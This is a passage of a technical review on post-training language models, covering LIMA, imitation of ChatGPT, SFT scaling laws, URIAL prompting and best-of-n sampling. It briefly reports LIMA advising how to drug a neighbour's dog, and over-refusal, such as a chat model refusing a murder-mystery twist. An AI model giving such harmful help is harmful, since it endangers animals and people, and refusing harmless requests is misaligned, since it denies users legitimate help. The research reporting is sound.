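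The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model, because it only has to learn how to present what it already knows.

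### What LIMA showed

The researchers wanted varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 examples from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote 200 more themselves. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text got worse while the answers improved, so they chose the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

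Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models.

| Opponent | LIMA equal or better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

The middle column makes LIMA look better than it is because it counts ties in LIMA's favor. If two equally good models tied on a quarter of the prompts, each would be "equal or better" on 62.5% of them. LIMA was equal to or better than Bard 58% of the time but lost more comparisons than it won. It had more wins than losses against text-davinci-003.

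Even a clear win for LIMA over the commercial models would be weak evidence about RLHF as a method, because those models had different base models. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude as a 52-billion-parameter model trained with AI feedback. It beat the larger LIMA, but for the same reason this doesn't prove that preference training made the difference. The only other model in the study with LIMA's base model was a version of Alpaca, tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. People tended to prefer LIMA, which is good evidence that a small, careful dataset can beat a large one of lower quality. But both models had only SFT. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the study would have had to include a version of LLaMA 65B trained with it, and it didn't.

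Zhou and colleagues investigated why LIMA succeeded by tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and having ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference.

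A few examples of the right kind could have a large effect. LIMA's fine-tuning data at first contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test chats the model stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained the model again, its failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The sample is small, but 30 dialogues can hardly have taught the model to understand conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

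Safety improved less. The training data included 13 harmful or offensive requests with answers that refused at least in part. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including 18 of the 20 without malicious intent but only 6 of the 10 with it. Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate, since 6 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. LIMA tended to fail when malicious intent was implicit. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving a trace, it suggested a medicine and explained how to give it.

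### Copying the style without the facts

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading such ratings can be in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the researchers also tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions with short answers found in Wikipedia.

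| Model | No tuning | Tuned on broad ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made both models worse on the test and did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge or programming.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned model did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question contained a list 83% of the time, so the most heavily tuned model matched ChatGPT almost perfectly in this respect. In one example, an imitation model explained a reinforcement learning method with a confident overview, four bullet points and a summary, but nearly all of it was wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise were unlikely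 to notice the errors.

The lower score on Natural Questions may overstate how much knowledge the model lost. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a model that has learned to chat may put the right answer inside a full sentence and be marked wrong. The 6,000 factual questions probably helped partly by teaching the expected format, since they can't have covered most of the facts in the test.

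Gudibande and colleagues agree with half of LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis, although their study is often contrasted with LIMA. They too think that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and they found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data. They reject the conclusion that a model with good ratings has caught up with ChatGPT. If tuning adds little besides style, it can make a weak base model sound like ChatGPT without making it much more capable.

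### When more examples keep helping

LIMA's results had suggested that performance levels off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data, up to 10,000 examples, and tested maths, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

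$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{1/5} \approx 1.58$. A model with 30% accuracy after 100 examples would reach about 48% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. The next tenfold increase would put accuracy above 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range of example counts.

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the errors of Llama 3 models tuned on different amounts of data, to see what the models learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as examples were added. LIMA's flat curve is consistent with this, because a judge of general helpfulness would mostly notice the qualities that a model learns first.

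They also tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 examples of the task in the test. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using LIMA's instructions for judges.

| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K), accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Grade-school maths, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA), accuracy | 21% | 36% |
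| Multi-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time, presumably because that model's answers were fuller and friendlier. On multi-step questions, the judge's choices matched the accuracy scores. Style therefore doesn't always mislead an LLM judge, but readers can't tell from a win rate alone when it has.

These results are evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough. Every gain Raghavendra and colleagues measured came from SFT, so the results don't show that preference data is necessary. A developer could instead read them as a reason to collect more supervised data.

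### Does tuning teach skills or release them?

A model that gets better at maths after 7,500 worked examples may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at using what it knew. The hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so both sides could claim the same result. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity:

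$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights, and $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. On this definition, alignment is superficial if short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

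Some of the programs were tiny. Olmo 3 32B reached 72% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, and 78% with one of 151 kilobytes. Without adaptation, none of the three base models tested scored above 30%. But for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, no program of any length raised the pretrained model's scores to those of the developer's finished version. The best adaptations scored 58% on GSM8K and 50% on IFEval, compared with 83% and 71% for the finished model. Part of that gap may come from training data for both tests in the developer's post-training, and the experiment can't show which stage produced the gap.

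The definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count, so the hypothesis becomes a curve of score against program length instead of a claim that could be false. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A thousand well-chosen examples take up little space, but Zhou and colleagues describe the mental effort of producing theirs as significant and hard to scale up.

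*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test and gets a more negative result. It counts as superficial only what a base model can gain from a change to its final layer, which turns internal signals into token probabilities. Such a change reproduced an aligned model's safety and low toxicity, but not its results on maths or truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit superficial changes to one layer, and that this method gave neither short programs nor high scores.

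The most striking recent evidence on reasoning comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on GSM8K solutions, many of which they had deliberately corrupted with realistic errors. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a check of the final answer as the reward. In the scores below, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

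| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Spoiled solutions only (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| 8 three-line sums, all correct | – | 60.9% |
| 8 three-line sums, all wrong | – | 69.3% |

SFT on eight wrong sums prepared the model for reinforcement learning at least as well as SFT on thousands of correct solutions. The model seems to have learned the layout of an answer from SFT, while it learned to calculate from the reward. The higher score after training on wrong sums is probably noise, and a difference that large between two runs is a reason to treat the exact scores with caution.

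This experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the reward came from a check rather than from preferences. SFT can also improve reasoning far more than it did here, as Olmo 3 Think's maths scores after SFT alone show. But other reasoning models wrote most of that model's SFT examples, so it is unclear how much supervised tuning achieves by itself.

### Borrowed alignment

Much of the data for SFT now comes from models that have already had preference training. Alpaca's examples came from an OpenAI model, the imitation models in *The False Promise* learned from ChatGPT, and even AlpacaFarm's SFT baseline copied text-davinci-003. A developer who uses such data collects no preferences, but the model still learns from answers shaped by preferences someone else collected.

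The SFT loss shows how the transfer works. If the answers come from a teacher $\pi_T$, the average loss for the student $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

$H(\pi_T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student can't change. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the two-answer example from the first section, RLHF raised the better answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.65. A student trained on enough of that model's answers would also give the better one 65% of the time, even though its training used no rewards or rejected answers. Real students fall short because they have fewer examples and often less capacity.

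Gudibande and colleagues found that as they trained their models on more of ChatGPT's answers, the models became less toxic and learned to decline questionable requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked to give ChatGPT that behaviour, and the imitation models acquired it by training on downloaded conversations. Models trained this way also pick up their teacher's weaknesses and biases.

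Scores reported in *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on selecting preference data, suggest how much the choice of teacher can matter. The team trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with and without extra answers from ChatGPT, and a separate reward model scored the results.

| Training data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 53.4 | 57.7 |
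| With ChatGPT's answers added | 69.6 | 70.6 |

On the original data, DPO improved on SFT by 4.3 points. Adding ChatGPT's answers to the data improved SFT by 16.2 points, and DPO then added only 1 more. SFT with these answers scored above Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, at 66.0. Someone comparing only the SFT model in the bottom row with the DPO model in the top row would conclude that preference training is unnecessary.

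But the 16 points don't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's preference training. ChatGPT also had a stronger base model and better supervised data than the models behind the original answers, so its answers might have been better training data even before RLHF. No published experiment seems to have separated these causes. Researchers could do so with public checkpoints, such as those of Tülu 3, by generating answers to the same prompts from before and after the preference stage and fine-tuning identical base models on each set. The difference between the two fine-tuned models would show how much of the effect of preference training carries over through SFT.

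LIMA is a better test in this respect because people wrote its answers, but its dataset still contains some preference information. Readers' votes helped to select 550 of the 1,000 examples. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the top-rated answer to each question and required a score of at least 10, and they picked the Reddit stories from among the most upvoted posts. This signal is far cheaper than a labelling campaign, but it doesn't let the model learn from its own mistakes.

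### Where small-scale tuning stops

A few hundred to a few thousand good examples reliably teach a capable base model to answer in the right format and tone. For a narrow task, examples of that task can also greatly improve accuracy. In a close review of 50 of LIMA's answers, 44 met the request, including 25 rated excellent. LIMA did almost as well on requests unlike any in its training data, although only 20 of these were checked.

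An error rate of 6 in 50 is high for a product, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can easily produce a weak answer. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* similarly argues that a few thousand examples can greatly improve scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval but don't always improve harder abilities.

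Balancing several aims is difficult too. In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about a million tokens of data for safety, borderline but harmless requests, and following exact instructions. They compared a random mixture with one they adjusted over five rounds, using each model's failures to choose the next dataset. The table gives the range of results across three tests with attacks and four with harmless requests.

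| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 51–91% | 4–11% | 74.7 |
| Random mixture | 1–22% | 18–36% | 47.3 |
| Adjusted mixture | 15–63% | 4–9% | 78.2 |

With the random mixture, the model became much safer but also refused many reasonable requests and lost over a third of its IFEval score. The adjusted mixture avoided both problems, though one kind of attack still succeeded 63% of the time. Because the experiment started from a released chat model, it doesn't show that SFT could achieve this balance from a base model. The adjustment also depended on feedback from repeatedly testing the model's own answers, which a fixed set of good examples can't provide.

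## How far do prompts and in-context examples go?

A developer with a few good examples can also put them in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The prompted GPT-3 in the InstructGPT study was a weak test of this option, because two of the paper's authors had each spent only an hour looking for a good prefix. More careful tests since then have sometimes found little difference between a prompted base model and a released chat model on single questions, but a large difference in longer conversations and with newer models.

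### A long prompt, and how to train it into the weights

Askell and colleagues put a 4,600-word prompt before every request, made up of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before the team had any tests to tune it on. The team then wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply the model gave a higher probability, correcting for how probable each reply was without the question.

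The prompt raised the scores, and the benefit grew with model size. Larger models also did better on the questions about harm, although no conversation in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompt made the smallest models write worse code, but it improved the code from the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

People also talked with these models and chose between their replies. But every model in that test had a prompt or a substitute for one, because a plain base model would not have kept to the format of a dialogue. So the test couldn't measure how much prompting improved the replies, though a prompt with 14 conversations seemed to work better than a prompt with one. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limits. A model that imitates a helpful assistant may also imitate the assistant's claims about itself, such as that it can book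 a flight.

Context distillation avoids the running cost of such a long prompt by training its effect into the weights. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus such as the pretraining data, $p_0$ is the original model with its weights frozen, and $p_\theta$ is the copy being trained. The original model takes the prompt followed by the text as input and computes probabilities for each next token. The copy takes only the text, and training moves its probabilities towards the original's.

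Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt differs from context distillation, which trains the model to respond as if the prompt were in its context. Suppose the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to produce similar lists, but doesn't train it to start with 64. Context distillation trains it to start with 64 even when the list is absent.

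The distillation loss resembles the one for copying a stronger teacher, but here the teacher is the same model with a prompt, so at best the copy behaves as the prompted model would. People preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality.

### URIAL: three examples in a fixed style

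URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", is the best-known attempt to replace tuning with a prompt. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It uses the same prompt of about 1,000 tokens for every question.

The prompt opens with instructions that describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Three example questions with answers follow under fixed headings. The questions are about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the example questions, so the model is likely to continue with an answer in the same format.

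"Restyled" describes how Lin and colleagues rewrote the example answers. Their answer about renewable energy opens with a greeting, gives each source a number, a name and a short explanation, and ends with a summary and an offer of further help, whereas a plain answer would be a short list. The answer about torture is a refusal, but it also includes sympathy for the user and a suggestion to talk to someone or report the theft.

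The team tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety. The averages below cover all six qualities.

| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | question in a template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
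| Llama 2 7B | plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | similar examples, retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's chat model (RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's chat model (RLHF) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral's chat model (SFT) | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |

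URIAL did much better than the other prompts. On Llama 2 7B it came close to Meta's chat model, and their scores were almost equal with safety excluded (4.34 and 4.36). It outscored the released chat models for the other two base models, Mistral and Llama 2 70B. But Mistral's chat model was tuned with SFT alone, so URIAL's only win over RLHF was by 0.07 points, on Llama 2 70B.

Some of that lead may come from the system prompt Meta recommends for its chat model. Lin and colleagues used that prompt, and they acknowledge that it may make a model put safety first too often. In one example, the chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and GPT-4 gave the refusal 1 out of 5 for helpfulness. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from the 70-billion-parameter models, they called 75% of them ties, preferred URIAL in 16.5% and preferred the chat model in 8.4%. With so few decided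 pairs, that difference could be chance, and the judges seem to have hardly told the two apart on these requests.

Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. They expect coding, maths and agent work still to need it.

### Do small changes in tokens mean a small effect?

URIAL came out of a study of what tuning changes in a model. Lin and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 requests with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer up to that point, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token.

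The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining 7.8% were mostly words of style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". The two models usually agreed on names and facts. Their differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches style, and took this as direct support for LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis.

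The figures measure how well the base model continues an answer that the chat model has begun, not how well it writes one alone. If the two models agreed on each token with a probability of 0.777, independently of the others, the base model would match the chat model's first ten tokens only 8% of the time ($0.777^{10} = 0.08$). Once they diverged, the base model would be writing a different answer, which the analysis does not cover.

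A single token can also determine the content of the rest of the answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the chat model writes a 60-token refusal that starts with "I cannot". If the base model ranks "can" above "cannot" but matches the chat model on the other 59 tokens, the two models agree 98% of the time, even though the base model would have helped with the burglary. The analysis counts "cannot" as a word of style or safety, which makes the change look small.

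Later work on reasoning supports this objection. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, using competition maths problems. When the researchers inserted the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, accuracy rose step by step towards the trained model's level. It fell almost steadily when they did the reverse. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' analysis on reasoning models and reports that GRPO shifted far fewer of the base model's token choices than SFT did, although both were effective. The number of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a training method has added.

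Rankings also don't show changes in probability. If the base model gives its first choice 60% and the chat model gives the same token 99%, the analysis counts the position as unchanged. A user who samples from the base model will get some other token 40% of the time.

### Newer chat models pull ahead

Lin and colleagues tested three base models, mostly on requests they selected themselves. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran the same prompt on more models with MT-Bench, a standard benchmark of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the score of the base model with URIAL, then that of the developer's own chat model.

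| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
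| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL scored higher only in the first turn, and only on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study. Even on Llama 2 7B, where their scores had shown a small gap, Meta's chat model led by 1.7 points. So a prompted base model can score almost as well as its RLHF counterpart on one benchmark and much worse on another.

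Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the first-turn score of the prompted 70-billion-parameter model barely rose, from 7.61 to 7.71, while that of Meta's chat model rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Meta's tuning may have improved, or URIAL may suit the newer base model less well. The scores don't show which. They also don't isolate the effect of preference data, because the chat models went through their developers' whole pipelines.

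For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was widest on maths, where a pleasant style helps least. The prompted model scored 3.25 on maths and the chat model 6.50, compared with 9.00 and 9.80 on the humanities. That fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model needs far fewer examples to learn the format of answers than to learn to reason well. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with its base model 0.82 points behind on maths and 4.02 behind on the humanities. Each category had only ten questions, so neither pattern is very reliable.

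Most of the gap on the newest models came from the follow-up questions. URIAL's examples all have a single turn, and LIMA had also handled conversations badly until its training data included some. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's examples, which raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for Meta's chat model. On Mistral 7B v0.2, the same steps raised the score from 5.55 to 5.68 and then 6.31, compared with 7.21 for the chat model. Adding six two-turn examples instead of three did not help further.

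### Decoding settings do part of the work

The user can change how the sampling routine draws tokens. The main setting is the temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of token $i$ to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even likelier, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. A second setting, the repetition penalty, makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared, which stops base models from repeating the same text over and over.

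Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for every model and a repetition penalty for the base models. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral 7B v0.2 these settings without any examples, it scored 6.61 in the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Good settings therefore brought the base model most of the way to URIAL's result. Without examples, the base model did much worse at higher temperatures, whereas URIAL's scores dropped noticeably only at a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. The released chat model did well at every setting.

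Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning concentrates probability on good tokens, so that even random sampling gives a good answer. A comparison that runs every model at temperature 0 doesn't show this benefit. Neither do Lin and colleagues' token rankings, which give each token's rank but not how much more probable it is than the next.

The base model looks better on MT-Bench than on some other tests. The next table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Apart from URIAL's own three, the examples were drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo.

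| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, win rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| URIAL's three | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 1 from SkillMix | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 from SkillMix | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 from SkillMix | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 50 from SkillMix | 13.8 | 15.5 |

Without examples, the base models almost never won, so settings alone were not enough here.

Tülu 3 8B, which was trained from the base model used in the right-hand column, scored 12.4 after SFT and 33.5 after DPO. Ten good examples in the prompt therefore did about as well as Tülu's SFT, but not nearly as well as its preference training. This comparison is rough because the scores come from two laboratories with different settings. It may also favor the prompted model, because GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the source of the examples.

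### Which examples help, and how many?

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, URIAL's written instructions made no clear difference to the MT-Bench scores, but its examples did, mainly through their answers. With three examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 in the first turn, compared with 6.83 when the prompt contained only the answers and 4.48 when it contained only the questions. Pairing each question with an answer to a different kind of question lowered the score to 3.73, below the 6.25 the model scored with no examples.

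Adding random SkillMix examples to the prompt raised the first-turn score, which levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Llama 3.1 8B can fit more than 200 examples in its context, but its score fell slightly beyond 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the style of the answers from a prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to learn much else.

They also tried choosing the examples by search. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples to URIAL in turn, kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, and repeated this for a fifth and a sixth example. The first addition raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, fairly close to the 8.27 of Meta's chat model. But the search used the same 80 questions as the final test, though with a different judge. On AlpacaEval 2, which the search did not use, the best of these prompts won 8.6% of the time,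 less often than three random SkillMix examples did.

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured what each example contributes. Let $o(q)$ be the base model's answer to question $q$, and $o_c(q)$ its answer with example $c$ in the prompt. If $v$ is an LLM judge's score for one quality, such as depth, the value of the example for that quality is the average change over a set of questions $Q$:

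$$\bar{\delta}_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(o_c(q)) - v(o(q))\big]$$

In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the answers in the 20 best examples from a large set of conversations. The original examples raised the average score over six qualities by 0.18 points. The rewritten ones, which were longer and friendlier and had an introduction, numbered steps and a summary, raised it by 1.02. The questions were the same, so the larger gain must come from the rewriting, although the longer answers also contain more information, not just more style.

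Including a single example of a refusal in the prompt greatly improved safety. Llama 2 7B scored 2.24 out of 5 for safety with URIAL's instructions and no examples, and 2.81 with three restyled examples of ordinary help. When Hua and colleagues made one of the three examples a refusal, safety rose to 4.45, while helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.09 to 3.95. Across all six qualities judged, this mixed prompt scored about the same as URIAL on Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, and 0.10 points higher on Mistral 7B.

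RIDE's larger gains call for some caution. In its best result on ordinary requests, Mistral 7B's score rose from 4.34 to 4.56, but its average answer also grew from 197 words to 277. Hua and colleagues argue that longer answers don't explain RIDE's better scores. They used only LLM judges and acknowledge that human evaluation should follow. They also report that Mistral 7B with RIDE outperforms the model's released chat version, but that version was tuned only with SFT, and URIAL had already beaten it in Lin and colleagues' test.

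### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Zhao and colleagues used SkillMix to test whether examples work better in a prompt or as training data. They put 3 to 250 of its examples in the prompt, as far as each model's context allowed, and fine-tuned the same base models on 3 to 4,000.

For Mistral 7B v0.2, prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them gave almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving as the data grew. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. Someone with only a few dozen good examples therefore loses little on single questions by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

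The result reversed on follow-up questions. Adding examples to the prompt lowered second-turn scores, eventually below those of the base model without examples. Fine-tuning on more examples raised them, and with enough data Mistral nearly matched its released chat model. The examples had only one turn in both cases, yet fine-tuning somehow carried over to conversations, while the prompted model kept imitating the single exchanges it had been shown.

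Zhao and colleagues looked for a reason in the token probabilities. On 25 fixed answers, URIAL changed the base model's probabilities a lot for the first few tokens, after which the KL divergence fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning on as few as three examples changed them throughout the answer. Perhaps the prompt mostly starts the answer in the right style, and that opening then keeps the base model in that style.

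### Prompts for models that are already aligned

All the results so far concern base models. Adding URIAL to a chat model lowered its average score. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 averaged 7.55 on MT-Bench without the prompt and 7.21 with it. The second-turn score fell most, from 7.18 to 6.48. When the prompt contained the three example questions without their answers, the first-turn score dropped from 7.92 to 4.29, partly because the model sometimes tried to answer all of them.

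Prompts are still useful for chat models. Developers routinely give them system prompts, and users can get better answers by explaining a task properly. But a prompted chat model's good results also reflect its developer's tuning, so testing whether a prompt could replace that tuning requires a base model.

### Base models since 2024

Newer base models might need less help. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample answers from the base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3's answers were informative and well organised, with coherent numbered lists, while Llama 3 often repeated general definitions or echoed the prompt. The paper calls Qwen3 more "alignment-ready", but this judgement is based on examples, not a measured comparison with Qwen3's chat version. Some of the readiness may come from assistant answers in the pretraining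 data, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says can't be ruled out for recent base models.

The format of the prompt still matters for these models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 produced gibberish with the chat version's template, so the researchers had to put a plain instruction to answer the question before each request instead. Comparing both versions with the chat template would therefore make tuning look far more valuable than it is. The researchers mention a fairer test, giving the base model in-context examples in a matching format, but they did not run it.

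## How far does selecting or steering outputs at run time go?

A developer can change a model's answers without changing its weights by writing a prompt, drawing several answers and keeping the best, or intervening in the model's calculations while it generates text. These methods avoid the expense of training a large model, but most add to the cost of every answer. They also tend to need a reward model or tuned model produced by preference training.

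### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws $n$ answers from the same model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In the two-answer example from the first section, the reference model gives the better answer with probability 0.20. With four samples, all are the worse answer with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$, so best-of-4 returns the better one with probability 0.59. Best-of-5 raises this to 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 of the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 0.5$. Raising $n$ therefore has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

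With more than two answers, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when none of the $n$ samples scores above it and at least one sample is $y$ itself. If no two answers have the same score, this happens with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n \;\approx\; n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

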